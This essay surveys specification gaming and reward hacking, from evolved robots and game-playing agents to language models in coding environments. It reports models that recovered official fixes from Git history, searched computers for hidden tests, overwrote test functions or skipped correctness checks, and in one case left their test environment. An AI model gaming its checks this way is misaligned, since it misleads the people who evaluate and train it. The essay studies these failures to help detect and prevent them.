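Sometimes the knowledge needed to spot a flaw was divided between people. In one task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 40 percent of the time, although earlier methods had often failed. It usually succeeded without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so that every monster on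 the screen kept changing its appearance. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring code recorded a success. Experienced players knew about hallucination, an ordinary part of NetHack, but had no reason to know that the scoring code identified the Oracle by its appearance.

Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight, which makes more cases seem to belong in the last group. They ask readers to make allowances for the experimenters, who they think can report their own surprise objectively. But some of these accounts describe events from 20 years earlier, and one researcher's surprise doesn't show that a colleague would have been surprised too.

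What people did before the result is better evidence. Krcah rewrote his measure of jumping to stop tall creatures from scoring well, but still did not foresee the creature that fell on its head. This suggests that exploits are hard to predict even for someone trying to rule them out.

### Why search finds what inspection misses

Many bugs appear only after an unusual combination of ordinary events. Someone who reads the code or plays the game in the usual way may never come across that combination, but a learning program makes so many attempts that it can find it by chance.

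Suppose each trial has a chance p of triggering a bug, and the trials are independent. The chance that N trials all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses an invented p of 1 in 100,000 and 798 trials per iteration, the number used by the evolution strategy that played Q*bert.

| Trials | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 200 (a person who plays 200 games) | 0.2 percent |
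| 798 (one iteration) | 0.8 percent |
| 69,426 (87 iterations) | 50 percent |
| 798,000 (1,000 iterations) | 99.97 percent |

Selection can then make a rare find common. An evolutionary algorithm might keep the best 50 of 798 candidates and fill the next generation with about 16 copies of each. If one candidate finds an exploit that always wins, and all its copies inherit it, 16 candidates will have the exploit in the next generation and about 250 in the one after. These will then take all 50 places, so the whole population will have the exploit in the following generation. The strategy that played Q*bert averaged its best candidates instead of copying them, so a single candidate's find had less influence and could be lost again.

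The formula assumes that p stays the same, but it changes during training. The platforms in Q*bert blink only after the agent completes the first level, so p is zero for an agent that cannot complete it. Likewise, an agent can trigger the treasure room curse only at the end of a level. Ecoffet and colleagues write that the best earlier learning algorithms averaged around 11,500 points, and that one of them solved the first level in 10 percent of its runs. Most earlier agents therefore never had an opportunity to trigger the curse. The value of p can also fall, because an agent that has settled on one reliable way to score stops trying others.

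Agents may never find an exploit that needs many exact steps. If each step requires one particular action out of six, an agent that moves at random gets five steps right about once in 7,776 attempts. It gets 20 steps right about once in 3.7 quadrillion attempts, so the chance of succeeding within 798,000 attempts is about 1 in 4.6 billion.

Learning the sequence piece by piece helps, but Ecoffet and colleagues describe a problem they call derailment. A learner has to repeat the part it already knows while still taking some random actions, which can spoil the sequence. If 5 percent of its actions are random, it completes a sequence of 100 exact actions only 0.6 percent of the time. Mhammedi and Cohan compare the hardest problems of this kind to finding a needle in a haystack, where learning can start only after one rare run succeeds.

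Long training without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that an environment is sound. Earlier algorithms had trained on the NetHack task and missed the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent extra reward for events that a language model judged to be progress in the game. They speculate that this made it explore further and reach rarer parts of the game.

### What made people look

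A score that was too good, or came too early, was often the first sign, as it was in Feldt's aircraft experiment.

A suspicious score can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a problem in which a set of rules must select and forward the right input signal. Lehman and colleagues report that the system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but the solution they tested passed every possible case. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

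Often the score looked normal, and people discovered the exploit only by watching the agent. This happened with the StarCraft agents that ran off the field. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at the agents' behaviour.

Watching an agent can also mislead people. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of video clips to teach a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

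In some cases only a specialist could see the problem. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on the fitness function, a standard measure in geology. But an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept them. Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses with a flaw that took no expertise to see. It beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

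All these signals depend on somebody expecting a different result. An exploit that raised the score by 5 percent and looked like normal play would probably go unnoticed. The published collections contain only flaws that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many others affected results undetected.

### A robot arm with a disabled motor

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution took five times as long after Moriarty and Miikkulainen modified the simulator.

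When the researchers watched the arm, they found that the change had exposed a bug that disabled its main motor. The arm could no longer turn directly towards targets far from its starting position. Instead, it had evolved to move its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that its inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target.

Lehman and colleagues do not explain why the slow movement didn't undo the fast one. On a base that turned without friction, the two movements would have left the robot facing the same way. The simulated base probably had enough friction to stay still during the slow movement but not during the fast one.

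The disabled motor is a bug but not an environment flaw, because it made high scores harder to reach. Exploits tend to reveal bugs that raise the agent's score, while bugs that lower it can stay hidden. Suppose a bug affects one episode in 1,000. If it reduces the score to zero, the average falls by 0.1 percent, which nobody will notice, and training moves the policy away from whatever triggers it. If it multiplies the score by 100, the average rises by about 10 percent, and training makes the bug more frequent.

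Learners can also hide a bug that handicaps them by working around it. Ecarlat and colleagues showed this by deliberately disabling a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to be able only to push a small box around, but the search algorithm found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

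Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed the dead motor because they knew from earlier experiments that learning was too slow. They might have missed it if they had looked only at whether the arm reached its targets. If the simulator had been new, they could easily have concluded that the task was difficult. The emulator error that kept Atari scores below one million was also a penalising bug.

### Using agents to find bugs

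Feldt's aircraft experiment led him to propose using evolution deliberately to test software. An evolutionary algorithm could search for inputs that produce unusual behaviour, and engineers could learn from the results which requirements they had forgotten to state. Lehman and colleagues write that later researchers identified this as important early work in search-based software engineering, which treats tasks such as testing and repair as searches for the best-scoring candidate.

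Such testers are useful to game companies because players will look for exploits after release. Deciding whether something is a bug is often the difficult part. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) explains that simple rules can detect a crash or a stuck character, but developers may have to specify by hand what counts as a logical error.

*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) describes an experiment that measured testers on three games with 12 levels and 45 known bugs. The researchers used reinforcement learning and tree search to build agents that tried to break the games, and they automatically checked each run for defects. They also collected 427 recordings from human testers. The agents found bugs about as well as the people did.

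Researchers at the game company Electronic Arts (EA) argue in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that changing a game often requires rewriting scripted tests, whereas a learning agent can simply train again. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), EA used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, and kept scripted bots for other behaviour.

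To look specifically for exploits in the ice hockey game NHL 26, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained an attacking player to score against the game's computer-controlled goalkeeper. The agent earned reward for goals, plus some extra for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. It could act only once every five frames, so that it would not rely on reactions faster than a person's.

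The first experiment ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times from different random starting points. Nine runs learned a snapshot from the left and 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. Each run settled on one of the two best strategies, so the runs were clearly not the independent searches for every possible exploit that the simple formula assumes. A tester would have had to repair the goalkeeper before the agents were likely to find anything else.

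Fuchs and colleagues trained a series of agents, one after another. After training each one, they recorded its most common type of shot and the average position of its shots over 100 goals. Later agents earned no reward for the same type of shot within two metres of that position. Training a series of 30 agents took 48 hours on one computer, and 19 of them found strategies that met the minimum scoring rate of 10 percent.

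When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The experiment used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The match is good evidence that the method can find real exploits, but Fuchs and colleagues do not report any that the playtesters had missed. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey.

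The researchers were looking for unexpected ways to score but had assumed that every goal would start with a shot, so their software recorded a strategy only when the agent took one. Some agents exposed this bug by learning to score without shooting.

The method is less useful for checking repairs. Two series with different random starting points found partly different strategies, so a new series can miss an exploit by chance. If a series has a 60 percent chance of finding an exploit, it would miss it 40 percent of the time even without a repair, so one miss is weak evidence that the repair worked. The chance of three series all missing it would be only 6.4 percent, but running them would take several days of computing. Fuchs and colleagues say that playtesters still have to try the old exploit by hand.

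More recent automated testers use language models not trained on the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compares one such system, TITAN, with Wuji, an older tester that uses reinforcement learning. TITAN detected 82 percent of nine bugs over repeated runs and did better than both Wuji and human testers. In one game both systems triggered every crash, but in another Wuji reached only about 30 percent of the places where a crash could occur. The human testers had only five attempts and concentrated on finishing the task, so the comparison probably understates what people can do.

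Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, ran a larger test at Riot Games. They used an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read about it. They prepared 48 scenarios, each in two versions, one with a planted bug and one without. The models were asked to complete the quests and report anything wrong. Another language model, with access to the source code and a list of the planted bugs, checked the reports.

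| Model | Planted bugs found, out of 48 | Other bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 |

The comparison between models is not quite even, because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes for each version and the other two had 30. The counts also depend on the judgement of the model that checked the reports.

These testers can report bugs that make a task harder, which reward-trained agents tend to avoid without leaving a record. In one session, an agent got stuck between a cart and a rock, freed itself after several attempts and went on with its quest. Maniar and Banatt's system lets an agent report such a spot and keep playing. But their agents mostly acted through broad commands such as "talk to this character", and in the bug test each model played each version only once. They would be unlikely to find a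 bug like the blinking platforms in Q*bert, which probably depended on an exact series of moves.

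## What the cases show about an agent's aims

People who describe an exploit often say what the agent was trying to do. Lehman and colleagues, for example, describe the Q*bert agent as committing suicide to kill its enemy and Ofria's digital organisms as "playing dead". These phrases attribute aims to programs whose aims nobody had tested. The cases do support a conclusion about what trained agents aim for, but a more limited one than these descriptions suggest.

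### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers know their environment incompletely.
2. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the environment pays for.
3. The behaviour that training reinforces can therefore differ from the behaviour the designers believe they are reinforcing.
4. So nobody can tell what a trained agent is after just from the objective its designers had in mind.

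The cases, including the welcome surprises, show that designers' knowledge is incomplete. Lehman and colleagues describe how Cully and colleagues evolved a large set of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. Cully's team wanted the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground. Evolution found a correctly scored gait that did this, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

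Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, provided the agent comes across it during training. This follows from how the methods work, so it doesn't depend on anecdotes. Which behaviour scores well depends on the whole environment, so a designer who checked only the reward rule would have missed the problem in CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets.

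Together these two claims imply that reinforced and intended behaviour can differ if something the designers don't know about the environment affects the score. The cases show that this has happened many times. It can also happen when researchers know that their score is imperfect. The goal of the dungeon game NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing, so researchers commonly use the game's score as the reward. The score rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

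The four steps support only the conclusion that the designers' intention is insufficient evidence of an agent's aims. Many readers draw the stronger conclusion that the agent aims at the reward itself. This requires the further assumption that training a policy to collect reward produces a policy that aims at reward, which is not among the four steps and which researchers disagree about.

### Bugs, obedience and repairs

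Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designers' false assumptions about the task, "a failure of abstraction" that can also happen in the real world. They are responding to the objection that many of these agents exploited simulator bugs, which the real world doesn't have. They add that designers seldom state these assumptions, because most concern details that never occurred to them, and that a more complex task leaves room for more false assumptions.

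It is also harder to prevent an agent from influencing its own objective when the task is in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It could do so by giving good directions or by nudging people to choose destinations that are easier to reach.

Lehman and colleagues report that Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a real chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance dropped, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically. Lehman and colleagues count the circuit as a valid solution because it did the task, but it would have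 been wrong to assume that it would work in another room or that its disconnected parts did nothing.

The objection holds for some of the physics errors, because a policy that depends on a coarse time step will stop working on hardware, and the training run will have been wasted. Flawed scores and measurements are more likely to carry over, because real tasks also need scores and measurements.

In these cases, the objective in the code differed from the one the designers had in mind. Other people concede this but deny that anything went wrong, since the agent did what it was told. Krakovna and colleagues agree with them when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm. Because these people concede the difference, their objection doesn't affect the argument. "What it was told" also has to be read very broadly to cover every case, since nobody told the Q*bert agent to make the platforms blink.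 Krakovna and colleagues do use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment. In that sense, every high-scoring agent has done what it was told, whether or not the designers got what they wanted.

Researchers often fixed these flaws once they found them, as Sims did with his creatures, but a fix can also lead to another exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, after designers stopped the StarCraft agents from farming the enemy's shields, the agents ran off the field.

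Researchers stop repairing an environment when they notice no more exploits, but some may remain. If an environment has five flaws that agents will exploit, and researchers have an independent 90 percent chance of noticing each, the chance that they notice all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Repair also depends on somebody watching the agent and comparing its behaviour with what they wanted, because the designers' objective is not enough to reveal what the agent has learned.

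### Anecdotes without a base rate

People chose the cases in these collections because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. Neither they nor Dharna and colleagues counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. If 100 exploits came from 1,000 comparable experiments, the rate would be 10 percent, but if they came from a million, it would be 0.01 percent. Unnoticed exploits would raise the true rate by an unknown amount.

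This doesn't weaken the argument above, which is only that reinforced and intended behaviour can differ. One well-documented case is enough to show that. It does undermine some broader statements in the collections. Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". Both groups have a lot of experience and may be right, but stories selected for surprise cannot show how common surprises are.

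The repeated searches of Montezuma's Revenge and the three training runs on Q*bert show how often agents found a flaw in each game, but not how many environments contain such a flaw. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a sample of environments before training and then inspect every trained policy, including those with unremarkable scores.

Retellings of these cases also differ in their details. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment, whereas OpenAI wrote that it ran the game through its Universe software. Earlier accounts disagreed about whether the boat's points were a shaping reward, and about whether the Q*bert agent lost a life with each jump. In both disputes, the accounts agree on what the agent did but not on why this earned reward. The stories are therefore better evidence that the agents did something unintended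 than of which flaw was responsible.

Statements about motive are even weaker, because they were interpretations from the start. In the plainest version of Ofria's story, some organisms stopped replicating when they received certain numbers, and those organisms left more descendants. Describing this as "playing dead" attributes a purpose to the organisms.

### Does the agent want points?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally not come to value reward for its own sake. His argument starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the training program changes the policy's weights θ after an episode by adding, for each action,

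Δθ = α × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took in that situation, and ∇ marks the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Gₜ is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. Reward therefore sets the size of the change to the weights. The policy maps situations to actions, and the formula doesn't require it to represent reward. Gₜ has no further effect once training stops.

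Turner gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Turner sees no reason why the robot should seize the button if it later works out that the button causes the reward, because training has strengthened its decisions about trash but never a decision to get at the button.

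Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He is answering a common objection, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. He also points to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without producing humans who try to maximise it.

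The boat in the lagoon fits this account. During training, hitting a target always earned points, so "earn points", "hit targets" and "keep turning here" would all have led to the same behaviour. To tell these apart, researchers could stop the lagoon's targets from giving the trained boat points and put points somewhere else within easy reach. A boat with only a habit would keep circling, while one that was after points and could detect them should leave. No such test appears in the accounts of the race.

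Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The boat gave up the race for points, but this is weak evidence that it qualifies, because training had never reinforced finishing the race except through points. A choice between points and targets would be better evidence, but the boat never faced one.

The Q*bert agent looks even more like it was acting from habit. It saw only the four most recent images, its weights no longer changed, and its million-point exploit failed in most of its evaluation episodes. These failures are weaker evidence of habit than they seem, though, because an agent that was pursuing points but couldn't trigger the bug reliably would also have failed.

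Habit can also explain behaviour that looks like collusion. In a method called PAIRED, one network sets tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The task-setter and the antagonist both get more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, with the task-setter applying physical forces to it. Dharna and colleagues report that the task-setter appeared to tell the two agents apart and pushed the protagonist harder, which they describe as collusion. They also suggest that, once the two agents had begun to visit different positions, the task-setter could simply have learned to push hard in positions typical of the protagonist. That would require no plan to help the antagonist, but Dennis and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism.

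Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would score higher by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training would then tend to favour the reward-seeking policy. This can happen only where the actions that earn the most reward differ from those that best complete the task, as they do when an environment has a flaw that an agent can exploit for reward.

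The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often reward and task differ. Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, found Turner's view plausible if the two matched almost everywhere and differed only where an agent took control of the reward. He found it less plausible if an agent could nearly always do slightly better by thinking about reward. Steve Byrnes replied that other features of training could outweigh a slight advantage. He also argued that an agent might come to like the task through its first few successes and, if it understood its own situation, avoid experiences that would change this. The old cases show that reward and task sometimes differ where designers expected them to match, but they cannot settle the disagreement because their agents had nothing like the understanding that Christiano and Byrnes assume.

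In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the policy picks actions without a built-in model for predicting their consequences. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward does aim at predicted reward, because its programmers built it to do so.

Even a model-free method can produce a policy that responds to reward. For example, a machine might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever might change from time to time. A network with no inputs can only learn a fixed preference, so it will keep pulling the old lever after a change. If the network receives its recent rewards as input, it can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further change to its weights. The networks that Ellefsen and colleagues evolved could respond to their last reward because they also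 received it as input. What an agent can observe and remember therefore matters as much as the training method.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "goal". The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which a learning process uses to adjust an agent, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. People keep learning while they act, but a program whose training has ended only chooses actions. Points were clearly the Q*bert agent's success metric, but it may have had no target state.

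### Correct rewards and unintended goals

An agent can also learn the wrong goal in an environment without flaws. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define this failure by behaviour, so they don't have to decide whether an agent wants anything. They call a model capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting,

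- the model is capable of the intended task,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. After training, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, losing reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

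The agent still steered skilfully round obstacles, so it had not lost its abilities. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability. The Q*bert case lacks this comparison. The agent also received its past rewards as an observation, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. An agent pursuing reward should have stopped following the anti-expert. Therefore, at least one agent trained by reinforcement learning was not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

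A smaller experiment shows how a means can come to look like a goal. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

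*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which an agent earned reward only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented this failure too. They warn that it is hard to foresee every kind of variety an agent will need in its training.

These experiments strengthen the conclusion that an agent's aims can't be inferred from its designer's objective. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers intend, the one they build, and the one that best describes what the agent does. For the boat, these might be finishing the race, the game's score, and circling the lagoon. An exploit arises when the coded objective differs from the intended one, whereas goal misgeneralisation arises when the agent's behaviour departs from the coded objective. Goal misgeneralisation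 can occur even if the designers know their environment perfectly, so someone who has found the flaw and knows exactly what the environment rewards still can't be sure what the agent will do elsewhere.

Making an agent more capable may not correct its aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what is rewarding. A better model of the world reduces mistakes, but if the model of reward is wrong, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

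Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They did not design the sphere-following agent to fail, but it is a single case. They propose estimating the base rate by taking features that stayed fixed during training, varying each one afterwards, and counting how many of the changes cause the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

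## Environment flaws found by language models in training

Language models have also earned reward through flaws in their training environments that the developers did not know about. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

### How a coding environment is built

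A coding environment usually starts from a fault that somebody has already repaired. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual method. The builders search public software projects for an issue (a written report of a fault, or a request for a change) and the change that resolved it. They then

1. copy the project's repository, which holds its files and the record of changes to them;
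2. reset the copy to the base commit, a saved snapshot from before the fix;
3. give the model the description of the issue and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands;
4. hold back a set of tests that fail at the base commit and pass after the fix;
5. run these hidden tests on the files the model leaves behind, and reward it if they pass.

In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise. No person has to judge the code, so developers can turn thousands of old repairs into training tasks. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for coding models, has the same design. GenProg also used failing and passing tests, but it kept only the repaired program. Here, developers use the test results to train the model that writes the repairs.

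Each kind of flaw from the older cases has a counterpart in this design.

| Where the flaw lies | Older case | Counterpart in a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The flipped Lego brick | Tests with so few inputs that code containing just those answers passes |
| The world the agent acts in | The treasure room curse | A copy of the fix somewhere on the computer |
| The simulation of time | Sims's twitching swimmers | A timer that stops before the program has finished |
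| The scoring program | GenProg's deleted answer files | Test code that the model's own code can overwrite |

Leaked answers are a bigger danger here than in most of the older cases, because a task made from a past bug fix always has a known solution, and its builders have to remove every copy. Agents learning to play Q*bert, for example, had no finished policy to copy.

### Fixes left in the repository

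Resetting a repository does not delete its later history. Git, the program that records the changes, saves every commit as a separate object, and branches and tags are names that point to commits. A reset moves a name back to an older commit, while the newer commits stay in storage until a clean-up deletes them, by default only after a grace period. An ordinary listing of the current branch doesn't show them, but a model can use Git to find commits that no name points to. This is a scoring loophole rather than a bug in Git, because the hidden tests check whether the files contain a working fix, regardless of where it came from.

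In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found leaked solutions while training a model on coding, terminal and office tasks together. In a SWE-bench task on the web framework Django, the model used a Git command to display the official fix and then edited the function. In CodeWorld, an environment where the model adds a complete feature to a project, it copied the feature's code from a leftover build folder. In FeatureBench, a similar benchmark, it took the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors.

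In one early training run, the model recovered code like this in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84 percent of those that earned reward. At most 28.8 percent of attempts can therefore have earned reward, because 42.84 percent of that share cannot exceed 12.33 percent of all attempts. Attempts that earned reward without recovered code made up at most 16.5 percent of the total.

A leak has most influence on training when the task is hard. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the training method compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

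Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other seven)

A positive Aᵢ reinforces what the model did in that attempt, and a negative one discourages it. If all eight attempts fail, every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If one attempt copies the fix and scores 1 while the other seven fail, it gets Aᵢ = 1 and each of the others gets −1/7. The model then learns from this task only that copying works. This mattered for most CodeWorld tasks because 2,559 out of 3,096 had no success in eight attempts in a trial before training.

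The choice of tasks can strengthen the effect. Zhang and colleagues spend 60 percent of their sampling budget on tasks that the model has solved at least once, and favour those with a success rate p near one in four by giving each task the weight

w = e^(−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task with one success in eight gets a weight of 0.88, and a task the model always solves gets 0.01, so the program picks the first about 80 times as often. The program cannot detect whether the one success was a copy. If the early run used this method, copying a fix would have returned the model to the same leak more often, much as each gem in Montezuma's Revenge led Go-Explore back to the treasure room.

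Zhang and colleagues removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build folders, the installed copies of the projects and the parallel directories. They also isolated and restored the test files so a model could not raise its score by changing them.

### Searching for answers in a sealed environment

Gui found the same behaviour while building coding tasks, then tested whether models would still look for an answer when none was available. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times, for a total of 540 runs. The tasks were drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui deleted the later commits, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. The tasks came from a private collection, so the models could not have been trained on these exact environments.

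Gui sorted the attempts by how far they went beyond what an engineer could properly consult. In the mildest, a model looked for later commits on named branches or tried to download the fix. In more serious attempts, it searched Git's raw storage for unnamed commits. In the most serious, it left the repository and searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the source or for the hidden tests.

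Nearly every model made such attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a timing fault in Linux, wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be there. It checked branches and unnamed commits, tried the network, searched the disk for a second copy, and then wrote its own plan. No model made such attempts on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding one entry to a description of an image format. The only thing on the list that Claude Opus 4.8 did was check which packages were installed, in one task about a build failure. Gui regards this as ordinary engineering.

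The experiment counts commands, some of which have innocent uses. Gui excuses package searches in the build task, but the same searches seem just as reasonable in another task, which concerned a package's dependency on system headers. The measure of difficulty is also imperfect. Gui treats tasks as harder when their rewards vary more between attempts, but the rewards don't vary when every attempt at a task fails.

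Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment doesn't test this, because Gui did not train the models. They might also have picked it up from text by programmers, who often look for an existing fix before writing one. Zhang and colleagues show that training can reward the behaviour, but in a different model. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with leaks and one without, and then put both in Gui's sealed environment.

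Some agents have gone further and left their test environment to look for answers, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Tests that a model's code can change

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in February 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make some programs 10 to 100 times faster. The system used language models in an evolutionary search for better kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. The company admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation program, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a report on the technology site Hackster. The company's statement, copied on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), credits readers who tested the kernels with discovering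 the exploit.

Sakana's short statement does not explain the exploit, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one consistent with it. The test first runs a correct reference program, which leaves its result in the chip's memory. If the test then reads the new kernel's output from the same place, a kernel that does nothing appears to have produced the right answer. Filling that memory with meaningless values before running the kernel would expose the failure.

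A kernel that does no work is extremely fast, so this flaw badly distorts average speed-ups. If 95 working kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the originals and five empty ones appear to be 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is 6.4 times. Sakana later published a new benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents it as an answer to exploitable loopholes in existing benchmarks.

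The AI CUDA Engineer and GenProg both searched for better programs, but a model that learns from such rewards can encounter the same kind of flaw. *Steering RL Training* studies a loophole that its researchers consider similar to the mistakes people make when building coding environments. The environment defines its test functions and then runs the model's code in the same session. A function in the model's code with the same name as a test function replaces the real test and can approve any answer. Gui lists other known hacks: deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a status that means success. Ending early resembles the GenProg crashes that the scoring program recorded as passes.

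Anthropic has studied reward hacking in its own production training. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) cites Anthropic's paper as part of the evidence that test-based rewards are vulnerable.

*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that a growing number of models exploited the evaluation on realistic, difficult tasks. It comes from the team behind GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software. Some researchers study hacking by setting tasks that no honest solution can pass, but the paper argues that such artificial tasks aren't necessary.

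### Rewards for the appearance of an action

Some reward code checks for a sign that an action has happened, and a model can learn to produce the sign without the action. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. OpenAI researchers trained a network on recordings of human play and then used reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward code counted it as obtained.

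The agent learned to collect these phantom items. Without a real crafting table it could not make a pickaxe, so it never reached the later rewards. Another version, which had also trained on recordings of just the first minutes of play, did not learn this behavior. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting basic tools properly. An agent that can earn the later rewards loses more reward by collecting the phantom table than it gains.

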